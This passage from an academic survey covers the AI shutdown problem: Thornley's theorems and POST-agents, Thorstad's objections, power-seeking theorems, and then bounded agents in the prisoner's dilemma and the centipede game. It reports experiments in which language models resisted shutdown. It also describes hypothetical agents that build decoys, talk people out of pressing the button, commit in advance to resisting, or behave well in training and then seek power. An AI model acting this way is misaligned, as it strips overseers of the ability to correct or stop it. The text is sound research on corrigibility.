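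Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has made a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad adds an earlier stage in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that a request changes two things.

One is the agent's beliefs, because a request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful. In the numerical example, suppose a request persuades the agent that there is a one in ten chance of a disaster worth −60. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3, less than the 4 it gets from shutting down. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will choose Cause.

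The other is what the agent's actions mean. An agent that cares about human preferences may dislike disobeying a request, in which case it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and the theorem no longer applies. With g at 0.5, a dislike worth more than 2.4 would make it choose Leave over Prevent. But a request is also a sign that a press is more likely. If the request raises g to 0.8, Prevent beats Leave by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the dislike must be worth more than 4.2.

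Defenders of Thornley could reply that the agent may not care about the harm. If it cares only about making paperclips, human alarm gives it little reason to expect fewer paperclips. Thorstad accepts that this would answer him, but he thinks defenders must argue that the agent would be so indifferent. An agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

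Thornley also doubts that engineers could rely on training an aversion to interfering with the button. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still make a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion could be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that engineers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

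Another possible reply is that an agent that obeys requests may still prefer not to receive them. Suppose it shuts down whenever asked, which is worth 4, and otherwise carries on, which is worth 10. If it can lower the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1, it gains 2.4, as in the original example. This reply works against an agent that merely dislikes disobeying, but not against one that treats a request as useful evidence about the consequences of carrying on, because that agent would want to receive the request.

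*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models. When the models could check that a shutdown request was genuine, they failed to comply with 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of requests in three coding settings. When they could not check, the rates were mostly higher, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent on command-line tasks. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4.

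### Designing an agent that is neutral about shutdown

Thornley proved his theorems partly to guide the design of safer agents. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he therefore asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would help. Backward Induction is a poor candidate, because an agent that couldn't think even one timestep ahead would hardly be useful.

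In 2024 Thornley found no condition that clearly passed both tests. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he argues for giving up Completeness, which the Second and Third Theorems need. He defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as each kind of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

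Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. A bounded planner that samples possible futures may also choose at random, but only between options it rates as nearly equal. A POST-agent's lack of preference has to persist however much the longer trajectory is improved.

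A POST-agent wouldn't necessarily choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world assigns some probability to every possible shutdown time, whichever option it considers, so it chooses between lotteries that cover the same trajectory lengths. He proved that, under further conditions, a POST-agent is *neutral*, meaning it never accepts a loss to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

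In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at timestep 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if it shuts down then | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of shutdown at timestep 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if it shuts down then | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing it yields one more paperclip in each case, so the neutral agent doesn't resist.

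This conclusion can be more sensitive to errors than the First Theorem. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always uses up some of the agent's time, energy or computing power, but the loss may be tiny. A bounded agent might overlook it, or mistakenly think resisting would bring a small benefit. Thornley suggests making resistance less attractive to the agent, for example by training it to have even a weak aversion to resisting or by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. This would also make the agent's errors less likely to change its choice.

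Thornley acknowledges some exceptions that don't depend on errors. A neutral agent might accidentally block its shutdown button by building a paperclip factory on top of it. It might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the last timestep brings the agent's user $0 or $3. People will let the agent continue if the last timestep will be worthless, but they will probably shut it down first if that timestep will be profitable. The agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown in the profitable case. This raises the average value of the longer trajectories from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the shorter ones worth $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is cheap enough. Once the coin has landed, however, the agent would pay nothing to resist. Like the coupon-holder, it has an incentive to commit before its preferences change. Thornley expects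 such commitments to be rare because of their cost.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to satisfy POST in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times, and repeating a trajectory length lowers its reward. The reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length, i is the number of the present run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

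Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent's first two runs were short. The reward for a coin in the third run is multiplied by 0.9 if that run is short, and by 1.11 if it is long. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, and collect as much as possible within the chosen length. Their agents learned to come close to this policy, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

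*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. An October 2026 update added experiments on four language models, because the order of the answer options had affected some of the earlier results. The models answered questions about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. After the new training, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88 out of 1 for randomness in their choice of shutdown time, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They still almost always chose the better piece of work.

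Cullen and colleagues then tested whether the models would give up points to influence when they shut down. In one question, the model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it scores 9. The model can write a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but its work will then score two points less in either case. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. The table gives the share of answers in which the models made such a trade, including results from a second set of questions in which the trade raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

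| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new training moved all four models towards neutrality, although it had taught them only to choose between outcomes that were certain. But on the main test they still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. This suggests that they violate a further condition in Thornley's proof, that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't pay to change their chances. He gives the example of a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream, so she has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to meet this condition, but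 these models often chose their shutdown time at random when they could pick it directly, and paid to change its chances when they couldn't.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. In his example, a game lasts two timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it only some of the time. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with policies that produce trajectories of the same length. Its loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the longer game increases.

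He compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection, about a man who demands $10 to protect your car. Refusing to pay is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the $10 and lose the windscreen. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference, because it would have to compare trajectories of different lengths. This defends the agent's reasoning but doesn't answer the complaint about performance, because the agent's owner may well prefer the longer trajectory.

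One of Thornley's own examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2, and if it is still running at the next timestep it will earn another $100. Stealing raises its chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. Working legally brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3, but a neutral agent steals because it gets an extra dollar that way whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. He also shows that neutral agents can be trained to invest, giving up $1 now for $3 later, when their choice doesn't affect the chance of shutdown. In practice, the loss will depend on how often an agent's ordinary work affects when people shut it down. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents perform when their score isn't adjusted for trajectory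 length.

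## Extending incentive results to agents that are not optimal

Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent already prefers carrying on to shutting down, or the reverse. Older results concern how common each preference is among all the preferences an agent might have. The first was a theorem about ideal agents, and later papers dropped the assumption that agents are ideal, so together they show what is needed to extend an incentive result to bounded agents.

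### What "most reward functions" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised it for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an ideal agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

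Here, "most reward functions favour one action over another" means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of rearranging those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to rooms A, B and C. Shutdown and the three rooms are final states, which the agent never leaves once it reaches them. It cares only about its average reward per timestep over an endless future, so rewards along the way don't matter. The final states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0, in an order drawn at random from the 24 possible ones.

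Shutdown gets the reward of 10 in six of the 24 arrangements. In each of these, swapping shutdown's reward with that of room A, B or C makes that room the best final state. Each of the six arrangements therefore yields three others, and all 18 are different, so shutdown is best in one case in four.

This argument avoids the computation that backward induction requires, because nobody has to work out an optimal policy. A theorist only has to show that each reward function that favours shutdown can be paired with one that doesn't. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" state and stays there, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising its average reward would avoid the ghost under most reward functions, although few of these resemble the game's own score.

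The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to settle on any particular spot in a room. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent whose goal is to end up anywhere else must never enter it.

### Rules that ignore labels

The figure of one in four doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. The table shows how often each of five decision rules chooses shutdown, depending on which reward shutdown has.

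| Rule | Shutdown has 10 | Has 6 | Has 3 | Has 0 | Average chance of shutdown | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Choose at random from those worth at least 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 8 |
| Look at two at random and choose the better | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 | 7.5 |
| Choose at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.75 |
| Choose the worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

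The average reward falls from 10 to 0, but the chance of shutdown stays the same. This follows from symmetry and doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Each rule depends only on the rewards, not on the labels "shutdown", "A", "B" and "C", so if two final states swap rewards, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely, so on average each of the four final states has a one in four chance of being chosen.

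*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) generalises this. A decision rule is *retargetable* from shutdown to other outcomes if every setting that makes it favour shutdown has n rearrangements that make it favour the other outcomes, and all the rearranged settings are different. For such a rule, at least n times as many settings favour the other outcomes as favour shutdown. If ties are included, shutdown fails to come out ahead in at least n/(n+1) of all settings, which is three-quarters with three rooms.

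The setting is often a reward function, but it can also be something else, such as a number from 1 to 6 in a rule that chooses shutdown only when the number is 1. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the result holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes rules that accept any option above a threshold, or that choose better options more often without always choosing the best. A rule that always chooses shutdown, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable.

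### Limits that still matter

The proof covers poor decision rules only if their faults affect all the final states alike. In the corridor example, the agent first chooses between two actions, shutting down and entering the corridor. An agent that picks at random shuts down half the time. To shut down only a quarter of the time, it would have to pick one of the four *final states* at random and know how to get there.

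Turner and Tadepalli discuss this difference using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. A rule that compares only the rewards of the actions themselves, and ignores their labels, will choose the ladder one time in five on average, so the player usually dies. An agent that compares the final outcomes usually lives.

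An agent may also be unable to reach an outcome, however strongly its reward favours that outcome. The early learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room in this game, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not make it go to them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, records how to return to places it has found and explores onwards from them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. In 2022 they thought that training agents was not yet dangerous, because agents then could not learn the complicated actions needed to resist being switched off. Language models have since resisted shutdown in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, at least in simple settings.

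Limited knowledge can even reverse the tendency. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent goes left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10^(10¹⁰), so an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only the third. If rewards are random, the best of the five final states is on the right 60 per cent of the time, so the ideal agent usually goes right. The learner knows of two final states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left two-thirds of the time. The counting argument applies to both agents, but for the learner it covers only the final states it has found.

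### Rewards that fit the training

So far the reward function has been arbitrary, but developers train agents towards particular goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered only reward functions that fit an agent's training, meaning those under which the trained agent acts optimally in every state it visited during training.

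Several very different reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine that such an agent enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on, and can no longer reach any state it saw in training. Training puts no limits on the rewards of the states ahead, so a reward function that fits the training data still fits if those rewards are rearranged. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect some of the other rewards repeatedly by returning to the same state. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of such a state makes carrying on optimal. With n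 such states, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under at least n/(n+1) of the reward functions that fit the training data, which is 75 per cent for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

A state is suitable if the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If a state is three timesteps away and the agent can then stay there, the visits are together worth γ²/(1−γ) times as much as a single visit at the next timestep, where γ is the discount factor. This ratio is 8.1 if γ is 0.9, which is enough for the swap to work, but only 0.5 if γ is 0.5.

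Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the fitting reward functions uniformly at random, which lets them turn a share of reward functions into a probability. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with a complete break between the old states and the new ones, and rewards that are never negative. If rewards could be negative, repeated visits might multiply a loss. Their agent still acts optimally for the reward it has learned, so they added training to the theory but did not combine it with Turner and Tadepalli's weaker decision rules.

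### From the theorems to a prediction of catastrophe

An argument from these theorems to the conclusion that AI agents will probably disempower humanity needs roughly four premises:

1. Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown and keeping options open.
2. Agents pursue whatever helps them obtain their reward.
3. They pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.
4. The reward function that an agent learns is like a random draw from the possible ones.

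*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the use of counting in the first premise with an example called Dreamland. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Adding ten such states to the corridor example in place of shutdown would bring the number of final states to 13. With random rewards, one of the ten would be best 77 per cent of the time, so most reward functions would now favour giving up control.

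Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two ways to respond. They can accept that agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers can solve the problem by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, but then counting states no longer shows what the agent will do. Defenders could reply that the states of the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many patients recover or how many paperclips exist, while the Dreamland states don't. This seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which differences a trained agent will care about, and that assumption doesn't follow from the theorems.

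### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* mainly argues against the premise that agents pursue whatever helps them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it acquired resources first.

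The result in the corridor example can change if avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward. If it reduces the reward by 5, shutdown is best whenever the reward for shutdown is 10 or 6, which is half of all cases instead of a quarter. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would find such losses small. Gallow answers that a loss is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply relies on an assumption about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

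Gallow then grants that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices they would favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and give it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' theorem. In the corridor example, carrying on also leaves more choices open, so the bias towards having more choices favours survival there. Gallow denies that survival and having more choices always go together.

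### How much power

Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Thorstad would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the theorems show at most that an agent with harmful goals would resist being switched off, not that an agent would have such goals. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it for a harmless goal such as saving the whales.

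Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that they give little argument for the step from keeping options open to taking everything. Gallow has suggested that disempowering people might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power helps with most goals, but proves that no goal that is useful in this way can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The idea therefore predicts nothing in many situations. It is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case that worries people most.

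### Is the learned reward a random draw?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others, since designers try to specify good rewards, but they say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks this concedes too little. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a reward function that is formally just as good, but he was never likely to acquire it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

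In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad makes the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar. On their assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely to steal an albino snake as not to, because it has never seen one. Real models learn general features such as theft and use them to judge new cases. He accepts that training may give agents too little practice with shutdown requests, but that is a different argument from the theorem.

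His objection is strong against equal chances, but a weaker assumption could still support the prediction. Suppose that each reward function that favours shutdown is w times as likely to result from training as each one that doesn't. With n other final states, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is

w / (w + n).

With three rooms and a w of 27, this is 90 per cent. With 99 rooms and the same w, it is only 21 per cent, so the number of alternatives matters if training makes each one less likely separately. But if the agent has learned a general rule, such as to stop when asked, the rule makes all the alternatives less likely at once, and their number hardly matters. Thorstad's examples are all of this kind. Whether a particular agent has learned such a rule, and will apply it in unfamiliar situations, depends on its training.

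Training might also have the opposite effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with harmful goals would behave well while it expected people to penalise misbehaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce those goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. This argument doesn't depend on a random draw, but it does assume that the agent has acquired harmful goals and understands its situation.

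### What happens when the label matters

Suppose training makes the agent add a fixed bonus to whichever final state is labelled "shutdown". The table shows how often the rules from the corridor example then choose that state, again averaged over the 24 arrangements.

| Rule | No bonus | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Choose at random from those worth at least 5 | 25% | 42% | 42% |
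| Look at two at random and choose the better | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Choose at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Choose the worst | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus breaks the symmetry, because swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A no longer swaps their chances of being chosen. It also makes the chance of shutdown depend on the quality of the decision rule again. With a bonus of 11, the ideal agent always shuts down, while an agent that looks at only two final states misses shutdown half the time. If training instead subtracted 5 from the reward for shutdown, the ideal agent would never choose it.

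Turner and Tadepalli could therefore drop the assumption of unlimited computing power only by relying on symmetry, and whether a real agent treats shutdown like any other outcome depends on its training. A theorist predicting the agent's behaviour no longer needs an assumption about computation that is certainly false, but does need one about training. That assumption may hold for only some agents, though experiments can at least test it.

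Some experiments already suggest that current language models do not follow a rule that ignores labels. After Schlatter and colleagues published their results, a team at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, the models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the team explained how to comply, and also when it told them that a more capable system would replace them. These explanations could not have changed the models' behaviour if the models followed a rule that ignored labels.

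## Results that fail for bounded agents

Turner and Tadepalli's argument relied on symmetry, so they could extend their result to agents that choose badly. Other results about ideal agents fail when agents fall only slightly short of the ideal. The best-known example concerns a game in which both players know which round is the last.

### Cooperation that unravels from the end

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

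Even when players can punish a defection in later rounds, they can still end up defecting in every round if both know that there will be exactly 100. No one can be punished after round 100, so both defect in that round, whatever has happened before. In round 99, both know that they will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so cooperating brings no reward and both defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who reason this way get 100 each, while two who cooperated throughout would get 300 each.

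In the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, around 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play 100 rounds. Both players knew some game theory, but according to Kamiński they went through cycles of cooperation and defection.

The ideal agent's policy is easy to find in this game, and a player with very little computing power could follow it. The 100 rounds can play out in 4¹⁰⁰ ways (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰), but the argument above takes only a few sentences, and the policy is just "always defect". The question is whether defecting is still the best reply when the other player's abilities are limited too.

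### Players who cannot count to 100

The game theorist Abraham Neyman answered this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He supposed that, before the game, each player must choose a simple machine, called a *finite automaton*, to play for them. The machine has a fixed number of internal states, which is its size. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action determine its next state.

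*Grim trigger* is a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against it, the best plan over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, when it is too late for punishment. The table shows what a player gets by cooperating until a given round and defecting from then on.

| First defection | Total against grim trigger | States needed |
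|---|---|---|
| never | 300 | 1 |
| round 100 | 302 | 100 |
| round 99 | 300 | 99 |
| round 98 | 298 | 98 |
| round 50 | 202 | 50 |

Defecting first in round 100 takes 100 states because the automaton has to count the rounds. As long as both players cooperate, the automaton receives the same input in every round. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same steps and never defects. So it needs a different state for each of the 100 rounds.

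If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can score more than 300 against grim trigger. Both playing grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, in which they cooperate in all 100 rounds. If one of them can have 100 states, that player can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

Neyman's theorem is more surprising because it also covers automata with far more states than they need to count the rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states it for any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds. If both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which the players' average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. With k = 10, that is at least 2.9 per round, even for automata with T¹⁰ states.

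The players can prevent each other from counting the rounds by using up each other's spare states. For example, they can open with a long series of randomly chosen moves and punish any player who fails to follow it correctly. An automaton that has to be ready for very many different openings may have too few states left to count the rounds.

Only a huge memory guarantees the original result. An automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other player might have made before each of the 100 rounds, so it can carry out any strategy. If both players may use automata that large, constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

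Neyman's theorem doesn't predict that players with less memory will cooperate, because two automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, whatever their size. Neyman's survey also gives a more general result for long games between large automata whose sizes grow more slowly than exponentially with T. Almost any feasible pair of average payoffs can then occur in equilibrium, instead of the single outcome for ideal agents, as long as each player gets at least the 1 per round they could secure by defecting.

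The result also depends on how memory is limited. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, and cooperation in almost every round can still be an equilibrium. But in *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), players prefer the smaller of two automata that would earn the same, and cooperation then cannot be the outcome even if the game never ends. A grim-trigger player whose partner always cooperates never uses the state for punishment, so she saves a state by removing it, and her partner can then defect without being punished.

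### The centipede game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' limits matter because they change what each can do to the other. In the *centipede game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, it is enough for one player to doubt that the other will reason perfectly. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns to take the larger of two pots of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles both pots and gives the other player the next turn. These are the payoffs in a version with four turns:

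| Where the game ends | Red gets | Blue gets |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Blue takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Red takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Blue takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4, Blue would rather take $3.20 than pass and get $1.60. Red expects this, so on turn 3 she takes $1.60 instead of passing and getting 80 cents. Blue therefore takes 80 cents on turn 2, and Red takes 40 cents on turn 1. Both would have got more if they had each passed twice.

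McKelvey and Palfrey tested this prediction with students in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994), the players sat at networked computers, and each Red player met each Blue player only once, so nobody could build up a reputation. Only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. Most passed on their first turn and became more likely to take as the pots grew. One student left with $75, but would have earned only $7, including $3 for turning up, if she had taken the first pot in all ten games.

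Red needs only a little doubt that Blue will take to justify passing. If she passes and Blue takes, she gets 20 cents instead of the 40 she would get by taking now. If Blue passes too, she can take $1.60 on turn 3. If Blue passes with probability p, Red's expected payoff in dollars from passing is 0.20(1 − p) + 1.60p, which is more than 40 cents if p is above one in seven.

McKelvey and Palfrey first suggested that players pass because they think the other player might be an altruist, who passes to make both pots bigger. They tested this with a version in which the two pots start equal and passing moves a quarter of one into the other. The total never grows, so even an altruist has no reason to pass. Over half of these games still went past the first turn, although all ended early. With Mark Fey, they proposed instead that people sometimes make mistakes and expect others to, but make costly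 mistakes less often. This model fitted both experiments without assuming any altruists.

### Two experiments with chess players

If people pass in the centipede game because they can't reason backwards, chess experts should take the money at once. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 per cent of the chess players in their field experiment did so, including every grandmaster, in a six-turn game with a largest possible prize of $256. Chess players stopped at once less often when they played against students in the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and his view of his opponent's.

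In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found almost the opposite. They recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments and paired each with an opponent in another room. The players did not know who their opponents were, but could probably guess that they also played chess. The payoffs rose from $4 and $1 to $256 and $64. The first player stopped at once in only 3.9 per cent of the 103 games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so.

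The same pairs also played two versions of the race to 100 for a $10 prize. In one, they could add at most 9 to the total each turn, so the second player could always win by bringing it to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Nearly 60 per cent of the chess players solved this version. In the other, they could add up to 10, and this small change affected their play considerably.

None of the players who reasoned perfectly in the race took the money on the first turn of the centipede game. They passed nearly 84 per cent of the time, about as often as players who showed no skill at backward induction. The race is an imperfect test, because a player can solve it by working back through her own totals without predicting the opponent's moves. But players gain nothing by trusting each other in the race, since only one can win and the winning strategy works against any opponent.

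Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about why people pass, because the same people played both games. It suggests that many players who can work backwards still pass, because they expect their opponent to pass or want to keep the larger total available.

The way an experimenter asks for decisions also affects when people stop. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people play six centipede games turn by turn, and also asked them to choose in advance the turn on which they would stop. Backward induction gives the same answer in both cases, but people stopped later when they chose in advance. The researchers explain this with a model in which everyone believes that the others reason less deeply and that the least sophisticated players choose at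 random. In a game where each player has three turns, a random player who decides turn by turn stops on the first turn half the time. One who picks a plan at random has four options, including "never stop", and so stops on the first turn only a quarter of the time. Someone who expects such opponents therefore has more reason to keep passing when everyone chooses in advance.

### What to believe after an impossible move

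Game theorists also dispute whether perfectly rational players would have to take the money at once. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that they would if their rationality were *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

Backward induction in the four-turn game requires more than rational players. Blue's choice on turn 4 requires only that he is rational. Red's choice on turn 3 also requires that she knows he is rational. Blue's choice on turn 2 requires that he knows that she knows this, and Red's choice on turn 1 requires one more layer of knowledge. A game of 100 turns requires 99 layers.

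Ken Binmore and others objected that the argument relies on what Blue would do if Red passed, although the theory rules out her passing. If Blue was certain that Red was rational and that rational players take at once, her pass shows that he was wrong about at least one of these. Philip Reny made the objection precise in 1992 by showing that even if the players all believe in one another's rationality at the start, they cannot maintain that shared belief after the first pass.

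Blue may then decide that Red made a one-off slip, in which case he should take the money, or that she is the kind of player who passes and will probably pass again. With the payoffs above, he should pass on turn 2 if he thinks the chance that she will pass on turn 3 is more than one in seven. But if Red expects him to see her as a player who passes, she has a selfish reason to pass on turn 1, so her pass would not show that she is irrational.

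Aumann's theorem holds despite this objection, because he assumed that players would choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach. But the objection is a reason not to treat that assumption as part of ordinary rationality. Aumann remarked in 1992 that most people would say that "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

The problem arises between players because a player's move is evidence about how they think, and so about what they will do next. With one agent, chance takes the place of the opponent. The driver has a probability for each level of traffic on every road, including roads she never intends to take, and she learns nothing new about the traffic from her own choice of road.

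A single agent can face a similar problem if it makes mistakes or doubts its own predictions. The sophisticated coupon-holder expects to see the film on the first Saturday. If she still has the coupon on the second, she has learned that she doesn't always do what she predicts. Going that day is worth 5 to her. Waiting is worth 4 if she goes on the third Saturday and 6.5 if she holds out until the fourth. She should wait if she now thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that she will hold out. An agent that never makes mistakes and knows this will never be in her position.

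### When an agent can rewrite itself

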